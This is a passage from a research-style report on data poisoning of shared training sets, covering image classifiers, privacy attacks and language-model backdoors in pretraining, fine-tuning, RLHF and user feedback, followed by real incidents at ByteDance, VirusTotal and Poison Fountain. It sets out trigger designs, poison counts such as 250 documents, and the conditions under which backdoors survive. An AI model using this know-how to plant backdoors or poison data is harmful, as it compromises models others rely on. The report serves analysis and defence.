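- When the researchers mirrored the target image left to right, it fell to 7%.

Some of the poisoned images weren't convincing either. One frog-style attack made a cat unrecognisable, although the original work described the method as clean-label. When Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed only small changes to each image, every attack became less effective.

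They also found that results varied greatly between pairs of classes, while the original researchers had mostly tested a single pair, such as frogs and airplanes. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* raised the same problem with average success rates.

Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a benchmark for comparing attacks, with random targets and small changes to the images. The strongest attack on a reused network, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker knew the network and 8.5% if they didn't. This difference matters in a consortium whose members have agreed to start from a particular public network, because any of them can download it and prepare poison on it, whereas an outsider would have to guess which network they chose. When the trainer built a network from scratch, the best method, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time with 500 poisoned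 images out of 50,000, and no other method exceeded 3%.

### Whether one sample is enough

In *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi and colleagues changed a model's answer for one known image by altering a single training image. One image was enough only when the trainer retrained just the last layer of an existing network. The attacker also knew that network. The popular claim that a single poisoned sample can compromise a model goes back to this paper.

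These conditions make the attack much easier. A frozen network can't learn to tell the altered frog from the airplane, so the last layer receives nearly identical numbers for both and almost has to classify them alike. If the trainer adjusts the whole network, the network can learn to separate the two images again. Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned images per target in that case, and the success rate of this version fell to 7% when the target was mirrored. The original result is therefore limited to one image and one layer, and doesn't show that one sample can plant a general backdoor.

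*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model or a ReLU network, a common type of neural network. Earlier proofs required the attacker either to poison a constant fraction of the training data or to know every clean sample. The new proof doesn't require the attacker to know individual clean samples, so it is relevant to a contributor who can't see what the others have submitted. However, it shows only that the attack is mathematically possible and doesn't address whether a defender could detect the poisoned sample.

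In the logistic regression above, the push on the corner weight is proportional to the number of poisoned images and to the brightness of the corner. With one poisoned image instead of 100, each pass through the data gives about a hundredth of the push, and many training methods also shrink unused weights slightly at every step. An attacker could compensate with a brighter corner, but only up to pure white. A column in a table of patient records might accept any number, so one extreme entry could have as much influence as hundreds of ordinary ones, though a simple check on the permitted range would catch it.

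A single poisoned sample could in theory compromise an image classifier with ordinary training, but this seems unlikely in practice. A hundred samples with false labels have been enough in small experiments, and a contributor with 5,000 scans could mislabel many more.

### Equal percentages, different attacks

These experiments don't combine easily into one rule, such as "0.2% is dangerous", because the same percentage can have different effects on training sets of different sizes. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by keeping the poison fraction at 1% and varying the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned examples rose in proportion. The attacks showed no consistent trend, and the curves for two of them crossed, so the attack that worked better on a small dataset worked worse on a larger one.

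One reason is that the number of images behind a percentage depends on the size of the set. One percent is 25 images in a set of 2,500 but 1,000 in the hospitals' pool. The type of attack matters even more. Chaudhari and colleagues used false labels and a patch, and their attack succeeded 100% of the time at a poison fraction of 0.17%. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a clean-label backdoor with six times that poison fraction succeeded only 1% of the time in a network trained from scratch.

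A figure from a paper is therefore hard to apply to another pool unless it comes with the number of poisoned examples, the size of the dataset, the kind of attack and the training method. It is safer for a consortium to treat these results as examples of what has worked, because they don't establish a percentage below which poison is harmless.

### Exposing other contributors' records

A malicious contributor may be less interested in changing the model's answers than in learning about the other contributors' data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning the training set can help with this too. Its main test was membership inference.

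Without poison, it is difficult to tell whether a model has trained on an ordinary record. In one example, a picture of a ship, models gave the correct class a probability of 99.99% to 100% if they had trained on the picture and 99.98% to 100% if they had not. The attacker therefore adds copies of the picture, all with the same wrong label. A model trained on these copies becomes confident in the wrong answer, but a little less so if the correctly labelled original is also in the pool. With 16 copies, the probability of "ship" was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had trained on the original and between 0% and 2.4% for the others, so any value above 2.4% showed that the model had trained on the original.

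The poison turns an ordinary record into an outlier, and it is easier to tell from a model whether an outlier was in its training set. Adding correctly labelled copies would have the opposite effect, because the model would then classify the picture correctly whether or not the original was there.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the share of training-set members an attacker could identify while wrongly accusing only one non-member in a thousand. On CIFAR-10, adding eight mislabelled copies of a record raised the share from 7% to 59%, and even one copy multiplied it by 1.75. The change was largest among the 5% of records that had been hardest to identify, where four copies raised the share from 0.1% to 43%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a patient is protected because their scan is typical.

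The eight copies used for one target made up about 0.03% of the 25,000 images that each model trained on. To save computing time, the researchers attacked 250 targets at once, so the models contained about 2,000 mislabelled images. They got similar results with 50 targets, and records they hadn't targeted became no easier to identify. This suggests that the attacks didn't depend on one another, but the models still contained far more poison than 0.03%.

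The attacker must also have the target's record, or something close to it. With only a similar image, Tramèr and colleagues still identified well over half as many members as with the exact one. A hospital might well have an earlier scan of a patient who later went elsewhere. However, the poison was not designed to avoid detection, and a curator who compared images across the pool could find eight identical scans with the same wrong label. The researchers also tried altering the images, but this did not improve the attack.

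Poisoning also strengthened two other kinds of privacy attack. On the Adult census data, it made an attack that guesses a person's gender from the model about 30 times as effective at finding its targets. It also sharply reduced the number of guesses needed to extract a secret number from a language model.

A much larger contributor can target everyone's records at once. Tramèr and colleagues considered two parties, such as two hospitals, who each supply half the pool, and had one of them give all its images the same label. When the attacker identified half of the other party's records, it wrongly flagged 24% of non-members without poison but only 3% with it. The attack would ruin the labels on half the training set, so it suits only an attacker who doesn't need the model to work well.

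Limiting how much any one sample can influence training weakens these attacks. When the researchers capped the loss on each sample at a moderate level, adding more than one copy of the target made the attack less effective. But the original attack, which uses no poison, stayed nearly as strong as before. A much tighter cap reduced that attack almost to chance but also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

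### Attackers who divide the work

One person can poison the training set and another can exploit the result. For example, a contributor can submit the mislabelled scans, and an outside customer can then query the finished model. Duddu and colleagues collected 28 papers on such combinations. Seven dealt with reconstructing training records, seven with making a model treat demographic groups less equally, and five with *distribution inference*, which means working out a general property of the training data, such as the proportion of women.

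Duddu and colleagues expected poisoning to make *model extraction* harder, and tested this. They reasoned that poison adds unusual cases, which a copy learns poorly. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. With 25,000 queries, the copy of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model gave the same answer as the original on 89.6% of clean test images. At the lowest poison rate they reported, agreement fell to 84.4%. On the harder CIFAR-100, it fell from 66.6% to 40.1%. But the poison had also cut the original model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62% to 34%, so the attacker was copying a much worse model. The test supports their prediction, but it would be more informative with a poison rate low enough to preserve the original model's accuracy.

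Attackers can also cooperate after training, without poisoning the data. Duddu and colleagues combined model extraction with distribution inference on a collection of celebrity photographs. With a stolen copy of the model, the attacker could correctly tell in 98% to 99% of cases whether 45% or 55% of the training images had a given property, up from 70% without the copy. Reconstructed training records helped only slightly with membership inference. On one dataset, they raised the share of members identified from 1.5% to 3.5%, and the gain shrank when the attacker used more of these imperfect records.

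According to Duddu and colleagues, a partner who already knows part of the training data gains less from such help. A contributor knows its own share of the pool, so it may have little need for an accomplice except to get access to a model that the consortium keeps behind a login.

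## Experiments on language models: documents, fine-tuning examples and ratings

A language model writes text, unlike a classifier, so poisoning can make it produce nonsense, false claims or answers it would normally refuse to give. Language models are also trained in stages, and people supply a different kind of data at each stage.

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. In *fine-tuning*, it trains on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers, written by employees, contractors or users. People then rate the model's own answers, or pick the better of two, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. A company that wants a chatbot trained on its own data usually starts from a model that someone else has pretrained, so its contributors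 mostly supply fine-tuning examples and ratings.

Someone who writes documents or fine-tuning examples can put anything in them. A rater can only judge text that the model has produced.

### Poison as a percentage of pretraining data

Until 2025, researchers usually gave the size of an attack on pretraining as a poison fraction. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and let the attacker write 0.1% of them. The models had between 600 million and 7 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. They then trained each model on clean data to make it a helpful and harmless chatbot, and checked whether the attack had survived.

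The researchers tested four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat private text from its instructions, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model a false belief or a preference, such as favoring one brand of printer over another. All except the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect after further training on clean data. The gibberish attack was the most durable. It worked on up to 100% of prompts and survived even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

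In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or about 600,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers always needed a fixed fraction, most individual contributors couldn't poison a large training set. But Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model, so they couldn't tell whether success depended on the fraction of poisoned data or on the number of poisoned documents.

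### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training set by keeping the number fixed while the set grew. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, described these as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments at the time.

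The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the data. They ran each test three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

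The researchers used the gibberish attack because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, they gave it the openings of 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and measured the *perplexity* of what it wrote next. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably damaged.

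The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size tested with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned fraction was 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000, or 0.00016%. The last column of the table gives the number of documents the attacker would have needed if the fraction had to stay the same as for the smallest model.

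| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Part of the explanation is probably that pretraining uses most documents only once. It adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of documents. A larger dataset means more batches, but if the batches stay the same size, a poisoned document has as much weight within its own batch as before. As with the white patch on images, the clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to counteract the poison. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for any remaining dilution.

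The researchers repeated the test with a different behaviour on Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved at many points in training. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point, with poison fractions between 0.1% and 5%. The poisoned texts switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Models trained on the same number of poisoned texts had about the same attack success rate, whatever the fraction.

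The attack needed more poisoned texts in total, however, when the researchers put more of them into each batch. When batches contained only poisoned texts, the success rate was high after four batches of 1,024, or about 4,100 texts. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, so concentrating the poison in a few batches wastes some of it. If they are right, the normal practice of shuffling everyone's data together before training helps the attacker.

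### Harder behaviours and later training

Both of these pretraining backdoors were simple, and Anthropic described the behaviours as low-stakes when it announced the results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the results don't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, because the attack only produced gibberish and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. This seems right, since almost any random text counts as gibberish, while stealing data requires a model to find the right information and send it to the right place.

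The language-switching backdoor also weakened slowly when the researchers trained the poisoned Pythia models on at least 1,700 further batches of clean text. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to find a pattern. Fine-tuning a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers worked faster and cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. The trainer didn't need to know the trigger, but did need to know that the unwanted behaviour was a switch to German. A team that doesn't know what an attacker has planted would have to guess which examples to write.

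Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it survived at a poison fraction of 0.001%. That was a million tokens, or about 600 of Souly's documents, so the backdoor worked with similar amounts of poison in both studies.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into *agents*, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They put the poison in the 100 billion tokens of pretraining data and used only clean data in the three later stages of training.

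At a poison fraction of 0.1%, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. The later training did little to remove the backdoor. For the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. The agent did as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tasks, and it almost never issued the command without the trigger.

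Documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose worked better than imitation chat transcripts, and they would be harder to filter out because they have no unusual format. Success also rose with model size. With the file-path trigger, it went from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest.

Much smaller amounts of poison had little effect. In single training runs with the rare string and the largest model, Hu and colleagues got a success rate of 20% at a poison fraction of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The smallest amount was 2,500 short documents with about 500,000 tokens in total, whereas Souly and colleagues had reliably made models produce gibberish with 420,000 tokens. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but they suggest that an attacker who wants a complex behaviour to survive later training may need far more than 250 documents.

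Hu and colleagues didn't vary the size of the training set, so the new results don't show whether a constant count would be enough for such a behaviour. Their largest model is also smaller than Souly's largest, so any figure for pretraining a model above 13 billion parameters is an extrapolation from these two studies.

### Poisoned fine-tuning examples

Many more teams fine-tune models than pretrain them, and experiments on fine-tuning have used even fewer poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who submits examples to a shared collection of tasks. They fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets. In most of the tasks, the model had to decide whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. They put between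 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of the datasets, with "James Bond" as the trigger.

The attack worked with as few as 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data. In the most successful cases, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly every negative text that mentioned James Bond, on thirteen tasks they had not been trained on. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest model.

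Wan and colleagues chose their examples by considering a much simpler model, which gives each phrase a weight and adds up the weights, like the logistic regression that learned to react to a white pixel. A training example with the label "positive" raises the weight of the trigger by an amount proportional to

x × (1 − p),

where x is the number of times the trigger appears and p is the probability of "positive" that the model currently gives the text. A friendly review that mentions James Bond twice might have p = 0.95, which gives 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. A hostile review with a false label, two mentions and p = 0.1 gives 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, or 18 times as much. This helps to explain why false labels make stronger poison. An attacker who must use correct labels can do best with lukewarm reviews that only just count as positive, and Wan and colleagues' method did tend to select these.

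*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) poisoned 1% to 10% of 5,200 fine-tuning examples (52 to 520) to make a model insert chosen content into its answers or refuse ordinary requests. Because the total stayed at 5,200, the number and fraction of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment couldn't show which mattered.

Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples separately from the size of the training set, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request was followed by a trigger. Each set contained the poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful requests that were refused, and harmless material for the rest. For a given number of poisoned examples, making the training set a hundred times larger made very little difference to the attack's success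 rate.

They summarised the results with a fitted formula. For b poisoned examples among n in total,

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b).

The term 0.86^b shrinks quickly as b grows, so the size of the training set soon has almost no influence. According to the formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is only a guide within the range they tested.

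They also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a pool of 100,000 examples from 20 people contributing equally, 90 would be 0.09% of the total and 1.8% of one contributor's share. A backdoor for harmful requests took more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama, and they couldn't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

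The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. For the language-switching backdoor, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to a sixteenth of its highest value. The number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate then rose from 20 to 90.

The position of the poisoned examples in training also mattered. In Llama, poison at the start was mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. A hundred poisoned examples at the end worked well at a constant learning rate, but poison at the end failed if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. Mixing the poison randomly among the clean examples gave the attacker the best results overall.

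*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned language models, describes the same pattern in earlier research, where a few dozen well-made examples were often enough to plant a backdoor. There is less evidence on whether a real attacker could get such examples into the training set. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning web pages.

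### A rogue annotator

The usual way to train on ratings is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). An annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers from the model and marks the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. The language model then writes new answers to the same prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

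Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, asked what one dishonest annotator could do in this system. The annotator writes harmful requests that end in a secret word and always marks the more harmful answer as better. The aim is a chatbot that complies with any harmful request containing the word but otherwise behaves safely.

The reward model's loss on each pair of answers is

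−ln(1/(1 + e^(−d))),

where d is the score of the answer that the annotator preferred minus the score of the other one. If the reward model scores a harmless answer 2 points above a harmful one, an honest annotator's choice gives a loss of about 0.13. The attacker's reversed choice gives about 2.13. As with other triggers, the reward model can reduce that loss without contradicting the honest annotators, by reversing its preference only when the secret word is there.

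Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public dataset from Anthropic with about 42,500 rated conversations. They added the secret word to some prompts and swapped the labels on the two answers to each of those prompts. They then trained versions of LLaMA-2, an earlier open model from Meta, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scored the safer answer higher, so a figure below 50% means it usually preferred the harmful one.

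| Poison fraction | Poisoned conversations | Reward model's accuracy with the secret word | Backdoor in the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | about 425 | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

It took only 212 poisoned conversations, or 0.5%, to lower the reward model's accuracy to 42.5%. Affecting the finished chatbot took about ten times as many for both sizes of LLaMA-2, probably because the annotator has no control over the answers the chatbot writes in the final stage. The harmful behaviour can spread only if the chatbot sometimes produces it and the reward model then scores it highly.

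Rando and Tramèr suggest that poisoning 5% of the ratings might be impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on how many people do the rating. If 500 annotators do equal amounts of work, the attacker would need to poison every rating from 25 of them. With 20 annotators, one person could reach 5% by poisoning every rating they give.

A smaller share, 3%, was enough when all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but the backdoor then had little effect on other topics. The full attack at 5% also worked on harmful topics that were not in the poisoned data. Fine-tuning on the same data without the reward model didn't produce such a general backdoor, so RLHF made the attack harder to carry out but broader when it succeeded.

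Poisoning 3% of the ratings, with no restriction on topic, also worked if the final stage went through the prompts twice, but not as well as poisoning 5% with a single pass. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the fraction matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen during training, which appears to conflict with the results of Souly and colleagues. However, seeing about 1,280 prompts twice is not the same as seeing 2,560 different ones, and Rando and Tramèr didn't vary the amount of clean data. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a fixed number of poisoned ratings would still be enough in a larger dataset.

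*Best-of-Venom* (2024), one of two later studies that used preference data for subtler purposes, tried to make models mention a chosen entity with a positive or negative opinion. Negative opinions were generally harder to plant. Every attack failed if the poison had too little effect on the reward model, which fits the gap Rando and Tramèr found between corrupting the reward model and corrupting the chatbot.

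*PoisonBench* (2024) poisoned 3% of the Anthropic dataset to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. It also poisoned 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset to make answers worse on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The trigger was the everyday question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt, so ordinary users would set it off without knowing. The researchers chose these percentages so that the backdoors would work, and an attacker might need less.

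### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an ordinary chatbot user who, unlike an annotator, doesn't work for the project and can only type prompts and vote answers up or down. The model writes all the text that goes into training, so the user must first get it to produce the false statement. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one and downvotes the true one. The random choice is useful because a user can't upvote an answer the model never gives, and upvoting an answer it always gives would teach it very little.

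The trick worked on real models. When asked to choose at random, GPT-5 gave the attacker's statement 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a smaller open model, gave it 47%.

For the main experiments, the researchers built a set of 2,000 rated answers, with 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public feedback dataset. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with KTO, a method that learns directly from upvotes and downvotes. They then asked it multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, without the instruction to choose at random. The rate at which the model chose the false option rose from 5% to 65% for questions about an invented animal called a "wag", and from 34% to about 81% for false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

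Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked open questions, such as "What is a wag?", the model gave its original answers, even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but no single user supplies half of a company's feedback. Insecure code required far fewer poisoned examples. With only 200, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already produce the insecure pattern, so the attack only had to make it more likely.

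The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The 11% is far below the 65% reported with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable.

Their results on dilution are consistent with those for documents and fine-tuning examples. For the false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false option 73% of the time when the training set also contained 10,000 ordinary ratings. The researchers suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't counteract the attacker's votes because it is mostly about other subjects.

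One person could cast 100 votes in an afternoon, whereas the annotator in Rando and Tramèr's experiment had to poison more than 2,000 conversations. But the attacks had very different goals. Hillel and colleagues wanted the model to pick one false statement from two options, while Rando and Tramèr wanted a chatbot that would comply with any harmful request. Hillel and colleagues also used KTO, which applied the votes directly to the model, without a reward model. They tested the single-user attack only in simulation and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

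## Documented cases and practitioner surveys

In the experiments, researchers set the attacker's level of access and knew exactly which samples they had poisoned. Both are less clear in real incidents. No public case closely matches the hospital example, in which one contributor hides a backdoor in a shared training set. In the nearest cases, an intern was accused of sabotaging his colleagues' training runs, and false samples turned up in collections that antivirus companies share.

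### An intern at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. In November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* named him as Tian Keyu and noted that companies in China rarely sue interns, let alone for such a large sum.

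ByteDance accused Tian of tampering with code, not data. In *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, Chen describes an internal notice in which the company claimed he did this because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. TechNode dates the alleged tampering to June and July 2024 and reports that, according to ByteDance, it disrupted a research project but no official ones. The company said that rumours of damage involving 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing while the company was investigating.

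The court found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, or about $75,000. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for a public apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-October 2026. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on a copy of the ruling, that Tian also had to forfeit his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum.

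On a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted using a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs. He said he did it because that intern had been stopping other people's jobs, and he denied poisoning anything. On the same day, former colleagues published a long document that contradicts him. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) goes through the document's technical claims and notes that they come from only one side. As of 15 October, Tian had not responded to these claims.

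| Account | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | June and July 2024 | Tian tampered with code and disrupted a research project |
| Tian, October 2026 | About ten days | He stopped or froze another intern's jobs about five times |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | Mid-March to 30 July 2024 | Tian corrupted training data as well as code, in two projects |

The colleagues' version comes closest to data poisoning. In the first project, they say, Tian corrupted text features on the group's shared server that a colleague was using to train an image model. The corrupted features passed the automatic checks, but the model produced coloured noise, and the colleague spent weeks looking for a fault in his own settings. If this is right, it was an availability attack by an insider who altered a colleague's data instead of contributing bad data of his own. In the second, much larger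 project, the colleagues say that altered code made some machines read the same samples repeatedly and skip others.

They also say that Tian attended the daily meetings where engineers discussed what they had checked and would check next. An outsider who plants text on a web page doesn't have this information. According to Huxiu, the engineers worked in shifts around the clock for more than two months before one of them found altered library code on a training machine.

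Three people signed the document with their names. iFeng checked their public profiles, found that they had worked at ByteDance and treated this as partial support for the document's authenticity. That makes the document more credible than an anonymous post, but the signatories were also affected by the alleged sabotage. The ruling doesn't establish which of the three accounts is correct, since a breach of contract is compatible with all of them.

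Even in Tian's version, someone with legitimate access interfered with his colleagues' training jobs over a dispute inside the team. None of the versions involves a finished model with hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, which would have given the engineers no failures to investigate. The failures in this case were visible from the start, and by the colleagues' account the cause still took more than four months to find.

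### False samples in antivirus collections

Antivirus companies have pooled data for much longer than AI laboratories have. Much of it passes through VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and see which antivirus products flag it as malicious. The companies receive the files and one another's verdicts, and can use both to improve their products.

In August 2015, two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, told Reuters that it had abused this system in a secret campaign to make rival products treat harmless files as malicious (Menn, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, 2015). The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some of their products reportedly deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. Dark Reading's *Reuters* (2015) dates the alleged campaign's peak to 2009 through 2013.

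According to the former employees, Kaspersky's staff studied how rival products recognised malware. They then added malicious-looking code to a common harmless file and submitted it anonymously. If the altered file was similar enough to the original, a rival's product would begin to flag the original too.

Kaspersky denied all the accusations. After a second Reuters story two weeks later, about leaked emails, Kaspersky Lab (2015) questioned whether the emails were genuine and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". In an earlier statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) described itself as a victim, saying that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, which led several companies' products, including its own, to flag harmless files. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attack, but according to Kaspersky it remained unclear who was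 responsible.

Kaspersky did admit to one experiment, in which it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal and deliberately labelled ten of them as malicious. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies' products were flagging those ten files too. Kaspersky published the results itself in 2010. MajorGeeks' *Kaspersky Denies Rumors* quotes its defence that the files were too useless for a false alarm to hurt anyone. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, also suspected that rivals copied verdicts, and told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had looked for ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted shared data.

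The public experiment is well established, but the evidence for the secret campaign depends on claims by former employees, and nobody has publicly identified the source of the 2012 files. It is also unclear how much of this involved machine learning, because a company can copy a rival's verdict without training a model on it.

The experiment still bears on pooled training data, where comparing contributors with one another works when most of them are honest and choose labels independently. If 14 of 20 contributors copy a false label from a fifteenth, that label has a majority of 15 to 5, although only one contributor was dishonest. Konstantinov and colleagues' filter would not reject the attacker for such a label, since most of the pool agrees with it. Hospitals that label their scans with the same commercial software could have the same problem.

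MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a later case as "VirusTotal Poisoning". In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. Someone had uploaded many samples to a sharing platform within a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that the uploader had used a program called metame to generate variants of a single original.

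Many of the variants did not run, yet several antivirus companies classified them as the ransomware. ATLAS concludes that the files poisoned the data used to train malware classifiers. The uploads and the wrong classifications are well supported, but the catalogue names no culprit or motive, and somebody testing a tool could have left the same traces. ATLAS also gives no figure for how much worse any classifier became.

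### Paid annotators

Deliberate sabotage by a paid annotator, the attack that Rando and Tramèr simulated, is hard to find in the public record, but workers taking shortcuts are much better documented. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model.

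These workers were trying to save time, so this isn't poisoning. But annotators who rely on the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes, so a project with ten annotators may have only a few independent opinions.

The case also suggests that some projects know little about the people who supply their labels. If the researchers had to record keystrokes to find out that workers were pasting in text, a project that checks only the finished labels would probably miss a single annotator who falsifies them on purpose.

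### Poison Fountain

On 11 January 2026 The Register, a British technology news site, reported on Poison Fountain, a project that openly invites people to poison training data. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reproduces the opening of the report, which describes the founders as a handful of industry insiders and says the project had been running for about a week. The founders are anonymous. According to Red Hot Cyber's summary of the report, there are five of them and some work at major companies, but nobody has confirmed this independently.

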